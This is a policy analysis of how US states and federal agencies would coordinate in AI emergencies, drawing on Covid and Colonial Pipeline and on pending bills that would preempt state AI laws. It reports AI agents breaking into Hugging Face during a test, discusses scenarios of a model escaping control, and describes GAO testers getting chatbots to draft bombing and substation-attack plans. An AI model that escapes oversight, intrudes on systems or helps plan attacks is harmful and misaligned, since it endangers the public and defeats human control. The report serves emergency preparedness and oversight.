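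Lack of practice made this worse. Most members of the White House task force had never worked together under pressure. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Lessons from the pandemic* (2022), Zelikow said that the federal government largely gave up managing the crisis around April 2020, and that local health departments were overwhelmed almost immediately. Cities and states then improvised. Those that brought businesses, churches and hospitals into their decisions tended to do better, whichever measures they chose. Zelikow's examples included Houston and the state agencies in Florida, which had learned crisis management from hurricanes.

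The group also concluded that partisan conflict was more a result of these failures than their cause. "Red" and "blue" states took similar approaches to closing and reopening, according to CIDRAP News' *High-level group distills failures, successes of US COVID response*. The group's conclusion may understate the role of politics. Wisconsin's legislature went to court less than six weeks after the governor first declared an emergency, before anyone could have judged how well the state was managing. The group's evidence came mostly from interviews, and some interviewees had reason to blame institutions instead of themselves. Its members called the book a sketch, not an exhaustive investigation.

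The finding about practice is the easiest to apply to AI because it isn't specific to viruses. The White House created its Super Intelligence Force only in October 2026. A state water regulator and the head of security at an AI company have had little reason to meet, but in the utility attack they would need each other's help within a day.

### Six differences between a virus and an AI system

The table compares coordination in each of the three cases with coordination during Covid. The pathogen case is the most similar because, once people are sick, it is an epidemic like any other.

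| Feature | Utility attack | Pathogen case | Escaped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Harder | About the same | Harder |
| Geography | Easier for orders, harder for mutual aid | About the same | Easier for orders, harder for mutual aid |
| Visibility of the harm | Harder | About the same | Much harder |
| Location of expertise | Harder | About the same | Much harder |
| Number of actors | Easier to cut off the model, as hard to repair the damage | About the same | Easier at first, harder once the model spreads |
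| Reacting adversary | Harder | Harder if the attacker is still at large | Harder |

The Covid Crisis Group thought the United States should have started mobilizing by the end of January 2020 but did not fully try to for another two months. An AI emergency could be over in days. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over four days in July 2026, and OpenAI's staff traced the attack to the agents six days after it ended. An emergency that short would prevent some of the conflicts of 2020, most of which developed over weeks as governors extended closures and judges heard lawsuits. The more likely failure in the first days is that nobody gives an order.

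The quarantines at state lines, a source of conflict during Covid, would also have no equivalent in an AI incident, because a governor cannot usefully stop a software attack with roadblocks. But mutual aid would be less reliable, because the same product can fail everywhere at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then emergency call centers in several states had lost service, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

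People notice an outage, but they can't see what caused it. Within days of the Microsoft outage in November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures at every US airport and the National Security Agency's classified network went down. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the NSA outage to the installation of security fixes and described the others as separate failures tied to maintenance and technical changes. If an attack occurs during a similar run of outages, officials may at first mistake it for another technical failure.

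Nobody outside the affected organizations has the job of investigating these outages. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major cyber incidents, has had no members since the Trump administration dismissed them in January 2025 (Hanson 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). Microsoft reviewed its own outage, and the FAA is investigating its own with its contractor.

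Medical expertise was widely spread in 2020. Many of the improvised groups that Zelikow's interviewees described drew on doctors from local medical centers, and almost every state has a medical school. Very few states have anyone who understands how a frontier model behaves. Most of the people with that knowledge work for the developer, which may be under investigation. In the utility attack, the states would still have their own experts on pumps and circuit breakers.

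Covid measures required hundreds of millions of people to change their habits. Officials need the cooperation of only one developer and perhaps a few cloud companies to cut off a hosted model. This is their biggest advantage in an AI emergency, but attackers may not need the best models. Google (2026) told a House committee in June that criminals get results from less sophisticated models by adding software built for the purpose. Google's researchers had recently found criminals using an AI model to help discover an unknown software flaw and turn it into a weapon they planned to use on a large scale. If such a gang lost access to one model, it could switch to another, possibly one running on its own computers.

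The coronavirus evolved, but it could not use published information, so releasing case counts helped everyone. A gang, however, can read a governor's press release and attack the utilities that have not yet followed its advice. Officials would therefore have a good reason to withhold information, which would mainly hurt the states and small towns that the federal government does not brief.

### A second comparison: Colonial Pipeline

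Large cyberattacks are more like the utility attack than Covid is, and state and federal governments have handled some of them without much conflict. In May 2021 a criminal gang attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. The company shut the pipeline down itself and restarted it five days later. The US Transportation Department relaxed limits on truckers' hours in 17 states and the District of Columbia, and governors in Georgia, North Carolina and elsewhere declared emergencies and eased their own rules. The state and federal orders were compatible because everyone wanted more fuel delivered.

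Information was shared less effectively. Colonial called the FBI, and CISA's acting director told senators that his agency had heard about the attack from the FBI, not the company. Drivers emptied gas stations across the Southeast, which turned a temporary interruption into a shortage.

Together, the two records suggest that governments would issue fewer contradictory orders in a short cyber emergency than they did during Covid, but that gaps in information would be at least as bad. Colonial is a limited precedent, though, because the attack hit one company, which knew about it within hours.

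### What emergency plans offer the states

The federal plan for a serious cyberattack dates from 2016. In December 2024, CISA published a draft replacement, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update*, and took comments until February 2025. The replacement was still a draft when Matthews described it in November 2026.

Under the draft, a White House body called the Cyber Response Group decides by consensus how severe an incident is. If the group's agencies disagree, the National Security Council decides. For a serious incident, the government forms a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which sets priorities for the response. Its regular members are federal agencies, and it may admit others "in limited circumstances". The plan is voluntary for states. According to the draft, there is "no one-size-fits-all solution" for coordinating with them because states handle cyber incidents in different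 ways. That is true, but it leaves federal and state officials to work out the arrangement during the attack.

The draft also covers only the cyber part of an incident. A separate federal group would normally handle physical consequences, such as a town without water. A governor in the utility attack would therefore work with one set of federal officials on the hacked pumps and another on supplying bottled water.

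In January 2025, cyber officials from New York and Washington State urged CISA to ensure that the updated National Cyber Incident Response Plan met states' needs in managing attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *New York, Washington call for clarifying role of states* (Livesay, 2025). CISA's *An Update on the National Cyber Incident Response Plan 2024* (2024) acknowledges that the 2016 plan does not tell the owner of an affected system whom to call. The draft update offers guidance on that but leaves out mandatory reporting. States also have an older channel in the Council of Governors, a bipartisan group that meets with federal security officials and worked with them in 2014 on a joint plan for state and federal action on cybersecurity. No public update to that plan covers attacks by AI agents.

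Planning for AI emergencies has focused on the federal government. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, written in 2024, examined three scenarios: a model that escapes human control, a foreign government that steals a model's weights, and a user who gets around a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. These scenarios are close to the escaped model and pathogen cases, but the paper assessed only how well federal agencies could respond. A year later, Somani and colleagues recommended that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and consider mandatory reporting. They also warned that ordinary security tools may not contain an advanced AI system. Their main recommendations are addressed to developers, AI safety institutes and governments in general, and give US states no separate role. Gruetzemacher divides the work after an escape into containing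 the system, neutralizing the threat and making infrastructure more resilient. State and local governments would do much of the infrastructure work.

Federal preparation is unfinished as well. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan left open who would carry it out and under what authority (CNAS, 2025). GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve its guidance for assessing the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, and as of February 2026 that work was expected to be finished in March 2027.

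Exercises have been narrower still. In June 2024 CISA ran what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents, and another that September. They led to a playbook on voluntary information sharing, mostly about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. RAND, a research organization, went further in the exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, participants played the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council and recommended a federal response to an AI crisis. Governors do not sit on that committee. No published exercise appears to have brought governors, federal agencies and AI developers together, so they have not had the practice that the Covid Crisis Group found missing in 2020.

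### What the chatbot test means for responders

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as attackers and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help. Two produced plans for a car bomb intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacking electrical substations, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, but the chatbots turned it into workable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

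GAO tried only one scenario on each chatbot, did not carry out every step, and found mistakes such as misplaced roads. OpenAI and Google pointed out that they have since replaced the models. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the investigation and will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, plans an early hearing. GAO made no recommendations.

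The main consequence for police is less warning. People who plan an attack over months may talk to others, buy things in odd quantities or visit the target repeatedly. Someone who plans alone in an evening leaves fewer clues, and the developer has many of them. In every GAO test the chatbot's safeguards reacted, in some cases by suspending an account. State reporting laws would not usually require the developer to tell anyone, because a plan that nobody has carried out is not yet a critical safety incident.

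Once an attack happened, responders would face a familiar kind of emergency. In December 2022, someone shot up two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and cut power to about 45,000 customers for several days. The county imposed a curfew, and state and federal investigators joined the local sheriff. A similar attack planned by AI would look much the same unless several happened on the same night. The GAO test is therefore better evidence that AI will make ordinary emergencies more frequent than that it will create a new kind of emergency.

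### The utility attack, from hour 1 to day 15

Suppose the attack begins on a Friday night in early 2027, and the gang again uses a San Francisco developer's model. The three state reporting laws are in force, but CISA's reporting rule for critical infrastructure is not.

| Time | States and cities know | States and cities may | Federal agencies know | Federal agencies may |
|---|---|---|---|---|
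| Hour 1 | One local utility has a fault | Run pumps by hand and open emergency centers | Little, apart from any alert from a power company | Help a utility that asks |
| Hour 24 | Their own outages, and others from the news | Declare emergencies, call up the National Guard and request help through EMAC | Utilities in several states were using the same products | Warn other utilities, send staff and form a coordination group |
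| Hour 72 | Which hospitals are short of fuel, and perhaps which model the gang used | Order the developer to cut off the model, in California's case | Which accounts the gang used | Declare emergencies, release cyber funds and press the developer to act |
| Day 15 | Which repairs are unfinished | Investigate, sue and stop their own agencies from using the model | Perhaps who the attackers are | Charge suspects and lift any restrictions on the model |

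Below, a forecast is well supported if much the same thing happened during Covid or a large cyber incident, plausible if current rules or a weaker precedent suggest it, and speculative if it rests mainly on a guess about how people would behave.

In the first hour, most utilities would treat the problem as a local fault or a failed update (well supported). That would be a reasonable guess after the outages of November 2026. Power companies must alert the Energy Department within an hour of recognizing a cyberattack that interrupts service, but water companies have no such federal duty, so federal agencies would probably hear about the power failures first (plausible). Some technicians would restart or wipe machines to get them working, which would destroy the evidence of how the gang got in (plausible). According to Matthews, CISA warned in 2022 that evidence is often lost in the first two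 days.

By hour 24, CISA and the FBI would probably see the pattern before any governor did, because utilities in several states would have called them (plausible). Their first difficulty would be deciding what to publish, since a warning that names the vulnerable product helps the gang choose its next targets, and a vague one is of little use to a small town. The agencies would likely tell a group of large companies first and the public later (plausible). When the agencies did tell every utility to install a fix at once, some utilities would break their own systems by rushing it (well supported).

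Meanwhile, governors would be answering questions on television. Some would call it an attack while federal officials were still calling it an outage (plausible). The draft federal plan calls for members of the coordination group to align their public messages, but governors would not normally be members. People would buy up bottled water and gasoline, even in states that had not been hit (well supported). States that use the same control systems would be slow to lend their technicians (plausible).

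At hour 72, on Monday night, the developer would probably have connected the gang's accounts to the attack and closed them (plausible). The gang might continue with a model it had already downloaded, but whether losing the accounts would slow it down much is speculative. Federal officials might still press the developer to restrict the model for all its customers, and the developer would probably agree, as AI companies did in June 2026 (plausible). The Covid record is most misleading here, because one phone call to a developer could achieve more in an evening than fifty governors' orders did in a month. But a hasty restriction could cut off state security teams that were using the model for defense (plausible).

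Competition for supplies would look more like it did in 2020. Large power companies would already have hired most of the private incident responders, so small towns would have to wait (plausible). Governors would ask for federal money under the Stafford Act, and the homeland security secretary could also declare a significant cyber incident, which opens a separate fund. In 2021, Congress put only $100 million into that fund, over five years. With two federal groups and two sources of money, states would send some requests to the wrong place and submit others twice, as they did in 2020 (well supported).

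By day 15, power would be back in most places, and some small water systems would still be running by hand (plausible). Cal OES might not yet have a formal report from the developer. If the developer decided on Monday that it had a critical safety incident, its 15-day reporting deadline would fall on day 18 or 19. Attorneys general in several states would have opened separate investigations and sent the developer overlapping demands for documents (well supported).

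There would be no agreed count of the victims (well supported). One state might count a utility that found the gang's software but never lost service, while another might not, much as states disagreed over whether to count probable Covid cases. The White House would review how well the federal coordination group worked, as the draft plan requires, but the board that could have independently reviewed the whole response has no members.

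The orders would be most likely to conflict at this stage. Federal officials might let the developer restore the model while California kept its own order in force and other governors barred their agencies from using it (plausible). The company would then face a dispute over reopening like the one businesses faced in April 2020, except that its customers in all fifty states would be waiting for the same decision.

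## How federal preemption of state AI rules would work

A federal statute that overrode governors' orders would quickly end a dispute like the one on day 15, when governors could make different decisions about the same model. Congress can displace state law in several ways, and the effect on a state's emergency powers depends on the statute's wording.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

In express preemption, the simplest kind, Congress writes into a statute what states may not do. If a federal law barred states from requiring frontier developers to report safety incidents, SB 53's reporting duty would end when that law took effect.

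Field preemption can occur even if a federal law does not say that it overrides state rules. It applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left no room for state rules, even ones identical to the federal rules. Nuclear power is the classic example. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, but it let California refuse to approve new plants for economic reasons. If Congress licensed frontier models as thoroughly as it licenses reactors, California could not impose its own rules for containing a model. It could probably still deny a data center a permit because of the strain on the electricity supply. No current federal AI law is nearly that thorough.

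Courts find conflict preemption when a company cannot obey both governments, or when a state rule obstructs what the federal government is trying to achieve. In the pathogen case, the first would happen if the federal government ordered a developer to keep its model running for federal laboratories and California ordered it shut down for everyone. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) is an example of the second. A driver sued because her car had no airbag, but federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, so the Supreme Court held that she could not use state law to insist on one of them. A similar conflict would arise in AI if a federal rule let developers choose between two ways of containing a model under test and a state rule required one of them.

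The statute in *Geier* had a clause preserving ordinary lawsuits, and the driver still lost. Similarly, if an AI bill had a clause preserving state laws, the clause would help the states, but courts could still find some of their orders preempted.

Preemption can also set a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Under a federal floor, New York could shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and California's 15-day deadline would have no practical effect because developers would have to meet the federal one anyway. Under a federal ceiling, the deadline would be 72 hours everywhere, and states would get earlier reports only if developers volunteered them.

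### Why an executive order cannot do it alone

An executive order can override state law only if a statute or one of the president's constitutional powers supports it, because the Supremacy Clause does not place executive orders themselves above state law. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow an international court's ruling about Mexican citizens on death row. Texas refused, and the Court sided with Texas because Congress had not made the ruling binding in American courts.

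Federal agencies can override state law by regulation, but only within the authority that Congress gives them. The CDC's eviction ban failed because the agency lacked that authority. A president who wants to displace state AI laws can sue the states, put conditions on grants where a statute allows it, or ask Congress to act.

### The PREP Act

During Covid, the federal government had one statute written to override state law in an emergency, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act). It lets the health secretary issue a declaration covering particular vaccines, tests and treatments. While the declaration is in force, people who make, distribute or give those products are immune from most lawsuits over them, and states may not enforce any requirement for the products that "is different from, or is in conflict with" the federal ones.

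The secretary, Alex Azar, issued a Covid declaration in March 2020. Its most visible effect was on pharmacists. States license pharmacists and decide what they may do, and some did not let them order tests or vaccinate young children. The PREP Act protects "qualified persons", which means people whom state law allows to give the product and anyone else whom the secretary adds. The health department used that second category in stages:

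- In April 2020 it authorized pharmacists to order and give Covid tests.
- In August it let them give routine childhood vaccines to children aged 3 to 18, after vaccination rates had dropped.
- In September, before any Covid vaccine was available, it let them give one to anyone aged 3 or older.

Pharmacists had to meet federal conditions, including at least 20 hours of vaccination training. The department's lawyers concluded that state licensing laws could not stop a pharmacist who met the conditions, and the Justice Department agreed in January 2021. Pharmacies in the federal vaccination program later gave roughly 300 million Covid shots.

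This worked without commandeering because the federal government required nothing of state officials. It removed a legal barrier for pharmacists who were willing to help. It also set one rule for the whole country in weeks, which no group of governors managed in 2020.

Courts mostly limited the PREP Act to the products themselves. Families of residents who died of Covid in New Jersey nursing homes sued for negligence in state court. The homes argued that the act moved such cases to federal court, and the federal health department supported that theory in January 2021. In *Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected it because the act created only one federal claim, for willful misconduct. Ordinary negligence claims therefore stayed in state court. Several other appeals courts later agreed.

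The PREP Act gave much stronger protection for the products it did cover. In 2024 Vermont's highest court held that a family could not sue a school over a clinic that had vaccinated their six-year-old against their wishes. A federal judge in Texas relied partly on the act in dismissing the state attorney general's suit accusing Pfizer of exaggerating how well its vaccine worked. North Carolina's highest court limited the protection in 2025 by letting a family sue under the state constitution after a clinic vaccinated a 14-year-old without consent.

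In the pathogen case, the PREP Act would again apply to the tests and vaccines. It would not apply to the general-purpose model that helped the attacker, and Congress has not passed a similar law for AI. The Act is also a warning for any such law, because it replaced injured people's right to sue with a compensation program that has paid very few Covid claims.

### The failed moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems, with some exceptions. Senators turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money to fit Senate budget rules. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium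 would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

The House version's lack of federal rules for AI companies might also have been a legal weakness. In *Murphy*, the sports betting case, the Supreme Court held that a preemption law must regulate private parties, not the states. The provision's defenders could have replied that it gave companies a right to operate free of state rules, much as Congress freed airlines from state control of fares in 1978. No court ruled on the question because the provision never became law.

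### The December 2025 order

After Congress failed to act, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It called for an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department that would only challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money left over after network construction.

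The order did not cancel any state law. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. One argument the order suggests, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, became harder to win after the Supreme Court upheld California's pork law in 2023.

MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to broadband funding influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming onerous state AI laws. Legislators in most other states kept going, and the number of state AI bills continued to rise.

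In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A court would probably give the statement little weight because it is not a regulation. The conflict argument could still succeed if a state law actually forced companies to break the federal ban on deceptive practices.

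### The fight over Colorado's law

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, required companies that made or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Trump singled it out for criticism in his December order. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law.

On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's law that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had been asking legislators to revise the original law since he signed it. No court ruled on either suit before the change, so the suits give other states no guidance on whether the federal arguments are sound. California would face different arguments in defending SB 53, which deals with catastrophic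 risks rather than discrimination.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the draft, for three years no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The draft exempted laws of general application and state laws about what happens after a developer deploys a model.

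The sponsors were open about the draft's effect on state safety laws. An explanatory document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. In return, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside audits. State attorneys general could enforce these federal standards, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

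The draft would probably have displaced more than the three laws its sponsors named. Courts have never interpreted the phrase "specifically regulating" in a preemption clause, but Bullock, who studies AI law, expects them to consider what a state law does as well as how it is worded. He points to *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain meat because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Federal law already reserved the regulation of slaughterhouse operations to the federal government. By that reasoning, California could not have avoided preemption under the draft by banning the sale of models trained without a kill switch. Bullock thinks the draft would also almost certainly have displaced Texas's AI law and Colorado's new one.

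For emergencies, the draft's most important distinction is between development and deployment. It defined development as a developer's acts on a model "prior to its deployment", including training and safety testing. In the utility attack, the gang is using a model already on sale, so a state order to cut off the gang's accounts would concern deployment and would probably survive preemption. In the escaped model case, the developer is still testing the model internally. A state law that let officials stop such a test would specifically regulate development, so the draft would block it. California could argue that an order under its general Emergency Services Act is different, but a judge might disagree after looking at what the order did.

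The line is therefore badly placed for events like the one a month later, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were running in a test, so a state order to stop them would have concerned development.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Under Section 9(b), states could not place "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and control over the AI their own agencies buy and use.

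A bar on "new" obligations might not apply to SB 53, because California could argue that its reporting duty was already in force. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) states that the clause is aimed at SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts, so a judge who gave weight to the sponsors' intentions would probably rule against California.

Developers would report instead to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The federal definition of an incident looks better than California's, because the summary lists loss of control without requiring that anyone be hurt. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation, whereas SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation.

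States would receive those reports only through attorneys general who opt in. The summary does not mention governors or emergency agencies. Cal OES, which now gets the reports directly, would have to rely on a separately elected attorney general to pass them on, and in the utility attack it would need them the same day. There could also be a gap in reporting at first, because the federal office does not exist yet. For comparison, the federal cyber reporting law of 2022 still has no final rule.

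The three barred areas do not include a state's power to stop a model. Of the four ideas in Newsom's September order, the July bill would probably have blocked the auditors inside labs, the outside verification and the wider definition of incidents. A requirement to build a kill switch might have survived, but probably without the independent checks on the switch. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. If the final act required containment and its preemption clause expanded to cover it, a state kill switch law would also be at risk.

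The July bill would also have let the commerce secretary restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could get an expedited hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. That would largely close the export control route used against Anthropic in June, though officials could still try to justify an export order on other grounds.

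The one-route restriction applies only to federal officials, so it would not stop a governor. But if the secretary's order expired on day 45 and the model came back while California kept its own order in force, the developer would argue, as Honda did, that the state was obstructing a federal decision. A court would have to decide whether the federal government had judged the model safe or had merely stopped restricting it.

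### The move to a federal floor

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces the July clause with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal act but keep more protective ones in force. The SAFE AI Act outline came out the same day. Rep. Sara Jacobs called that act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican and one of its sponsors, said it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Neither bill's full text is public.

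A federal floor is easy to apply to a single number, such as a reporting deadline, but harder to apply to a whole statute. If the federal deadline were 72 hours, the 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 would be weaker, but the law's summaries of the risks of using models internally might go further than the federal rule. A court could compare the laws provision by provision, as federal medical privacy rules do with stricter state laws, and keep the summaries. If Congress instead required each state law to be more protective as a whole, SB 53 might be preempted entirely because of its slower deadline. In an emergency, a developer that disliked a state order would have an incentive to argue that federal law preempted it, so the bill should name someone who can settle the question quickly.

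A federal floor would also not automatically protect a state shutdown order from a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. Congress can permit states to burden interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court requires it to do so in unmistakably clear terms. A clause that only preserved stronger state laws might not be clear enough to let California turn off a model for customers in Texas.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, let the company challenge that decision in federal court, and override state AI laws. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could say which state laws the bill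 would override.

### What each text would leave to the states

The answers below are readings of the published wording or, where there is no bill text, of what the sponsors have released.

| Text | SB 53 reporting | State power to stop a model | Attorneys general's own lawsuits | Federal duty in return | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Blocked for ten years | General emergency powers probably survive; a law aimed at AI does not | Survive under general laws | None | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
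| Executive Order 14365 | Survives | Survives | Survive | None | In force, with no court ruling against a state AI law |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Blocked for three years | Probably survives for released models; doubtful for models in testing | Survive under general laws | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | Discussion draft; sponsors moved to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Probably blocked | Probably survives unless it obstructs a federal order | Survive under general laws | Similar duties, plus federal shutdown orders | Introduced; under revision |
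| FRONTIER Act (November 2026 revision) | Survives where stronger than the federal rule | Probably survives | Probably survive | Full wording not yet published | Summary only |
| SAFE AI Act | Probably survives where stronger | Probably survives | Probably survive | Safety frameworks, incident reports and power to stop models | Outline only |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Probably blocked | Unclear | Unclear | Duty of care and federal power to block releases | No text published as of September |

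Most of these texts would limit attorneys general less than governors, because the consumer protection and nuisance laws that attorneys general rely on apply to every business. Bonta's suit against OpenAI would probably have continued under any of the House bills. An injunction controlling how OpenAI tests its models would be more likely to be preempted, because it would work much like a state rule on AI development.

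None of the bills is close to passage. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on that bill since it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argues that any preemption law will need votes from both parties. Democrats take over the House in January, and the revised FRONTIER Act already reflects what many of them wanted.

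The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses then. The New York and Illinois reporting laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

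## Preemption or state experiments: weighing the arguments

If the current Congress passes nothing, the New York and Illinois laws will be in force when the next one meets, and its members will have to decide whether to override them. Arguments about preemption usually conflate who should write the rules developers follow in ordinary times, such as what they test and report, with who should give orders once an AI emergency has begun. Letting states set different reporting deadlines may lead to a good one, but governors who disagree about whether to shut down a model during an emergency could do a lot of damage.

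### Two states and a spillover

Economists' standard approach to the first decision goes back to Wallace Oates's *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). Oates argued that local governments should set policy when its effects stay local, because they can fit it to their residents' needs. The argument weakens as more of the benefit or harm falls on people elsewhere.

Suppose states A and B each decide how much precaution, *x*, to require of AI developers within their borders. Precaution costs *x*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Let *b* measure how much a state's residents gain from safety, and let *k* be the share of the benefit that crosses the border. A unit of precaution in state *i* is then worth (1 − *k*) × *b*ᵢ to its own residents and *k* × *b*ⱼ to residents of the other state, *j*. At *k* = 0.5, a precaution protects both states equally. State A, where hospitals and utilities rely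 heavily on AI, has *b* = 6, and state B has *b* = 2.

The best level for state *i*, when everyone's welfare counts, is (1 − *k*)*b*ᵢ + *kb*ⱼ. A government that counts only its own residents chooses (1 − *k*)*b*ᵢ. Because the cost is quadratic, the welfare lost in each state is half the square of the gap between the actual level and the best one.

With *k* = 0.1, the best levels are 5.6 in A and 2.4 in B. Left alone, the states choose 5.4 and 1.8, and the total loss is (0.2² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.20. A single national rule set at the average, 4, is off by 1.6 in both states, and the loss is 2.56. With *k* = 0.4, the best levels are 4.4 and 3.6, so a national rule of 4 suits both states fairly well. Left alone, they choose 3.6 and 1.2, because each ignores its neighbor's gains.

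| Who sets the rule | Loss at *k* = 0.1 | Loss at *k* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each state for itself | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| One national rule at 4 | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| Federal floor at 4, states may exceed it | 1.30 | 0.16 |
| State A's rule applies in both states | 6.56 | 4.16 |
| Federal law blocks state rules and sets none | 18.56 | 16.16 |

In the fourth row, companies build one product for both states and follow the stricter rule. State A counts all the protection its residents get but only its own share of the cost, so it picks 6. The last row sets precaution to zero, which exaggerates the loss because companies would take some care anyway.

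The single national rule becomes better than separate rules at a *k* of about 0.24, and the floor does so at 0.20. In this example the floor is never worse than the single rule, and a low floor can do very well. With *k* = 0.1, a floor of 2.4 would bring B up to its best level, leave A free to go higher, and lose only 0.02. A legislator who is unsure how far the benefits spread should therefore prefer a modest floor to a demanding one.

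In frontier AI, *k* varies with the type of precaution. It is near the top of its range for precautions during development, such as containing a model under test or guarding its weights, because a developer builds one model and sells it everywhere. California has fewer than one in eight Americans, so if the harm from an escaped model fell evenly across the country, roughly seven-eighths of the benefit of Californian containment rules would go to people who can't vote there. For rules about use, *k* is near the bottom. If Ohio makes a Cleveland hospital keep a manual backup for its AI system, the rule mostly protects patients in Cleveland. Patching a water company's pumps is somewhere in between, since the patch protects the town but also denies a gang a place to practice for attacks elsewhere.

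The model therefore supports a national minimum standard for how companies develop AI models and local choice about how people use them. The House draft of June 2026 made nearly the same division between development and use, but used it to bar states from going further.

The model also assumes that officials know how much each precaution is worth. With AI they mostly don't, and the best argument for letting states set different rules is that it helps officials find out.

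### Three arguments for a single national rule

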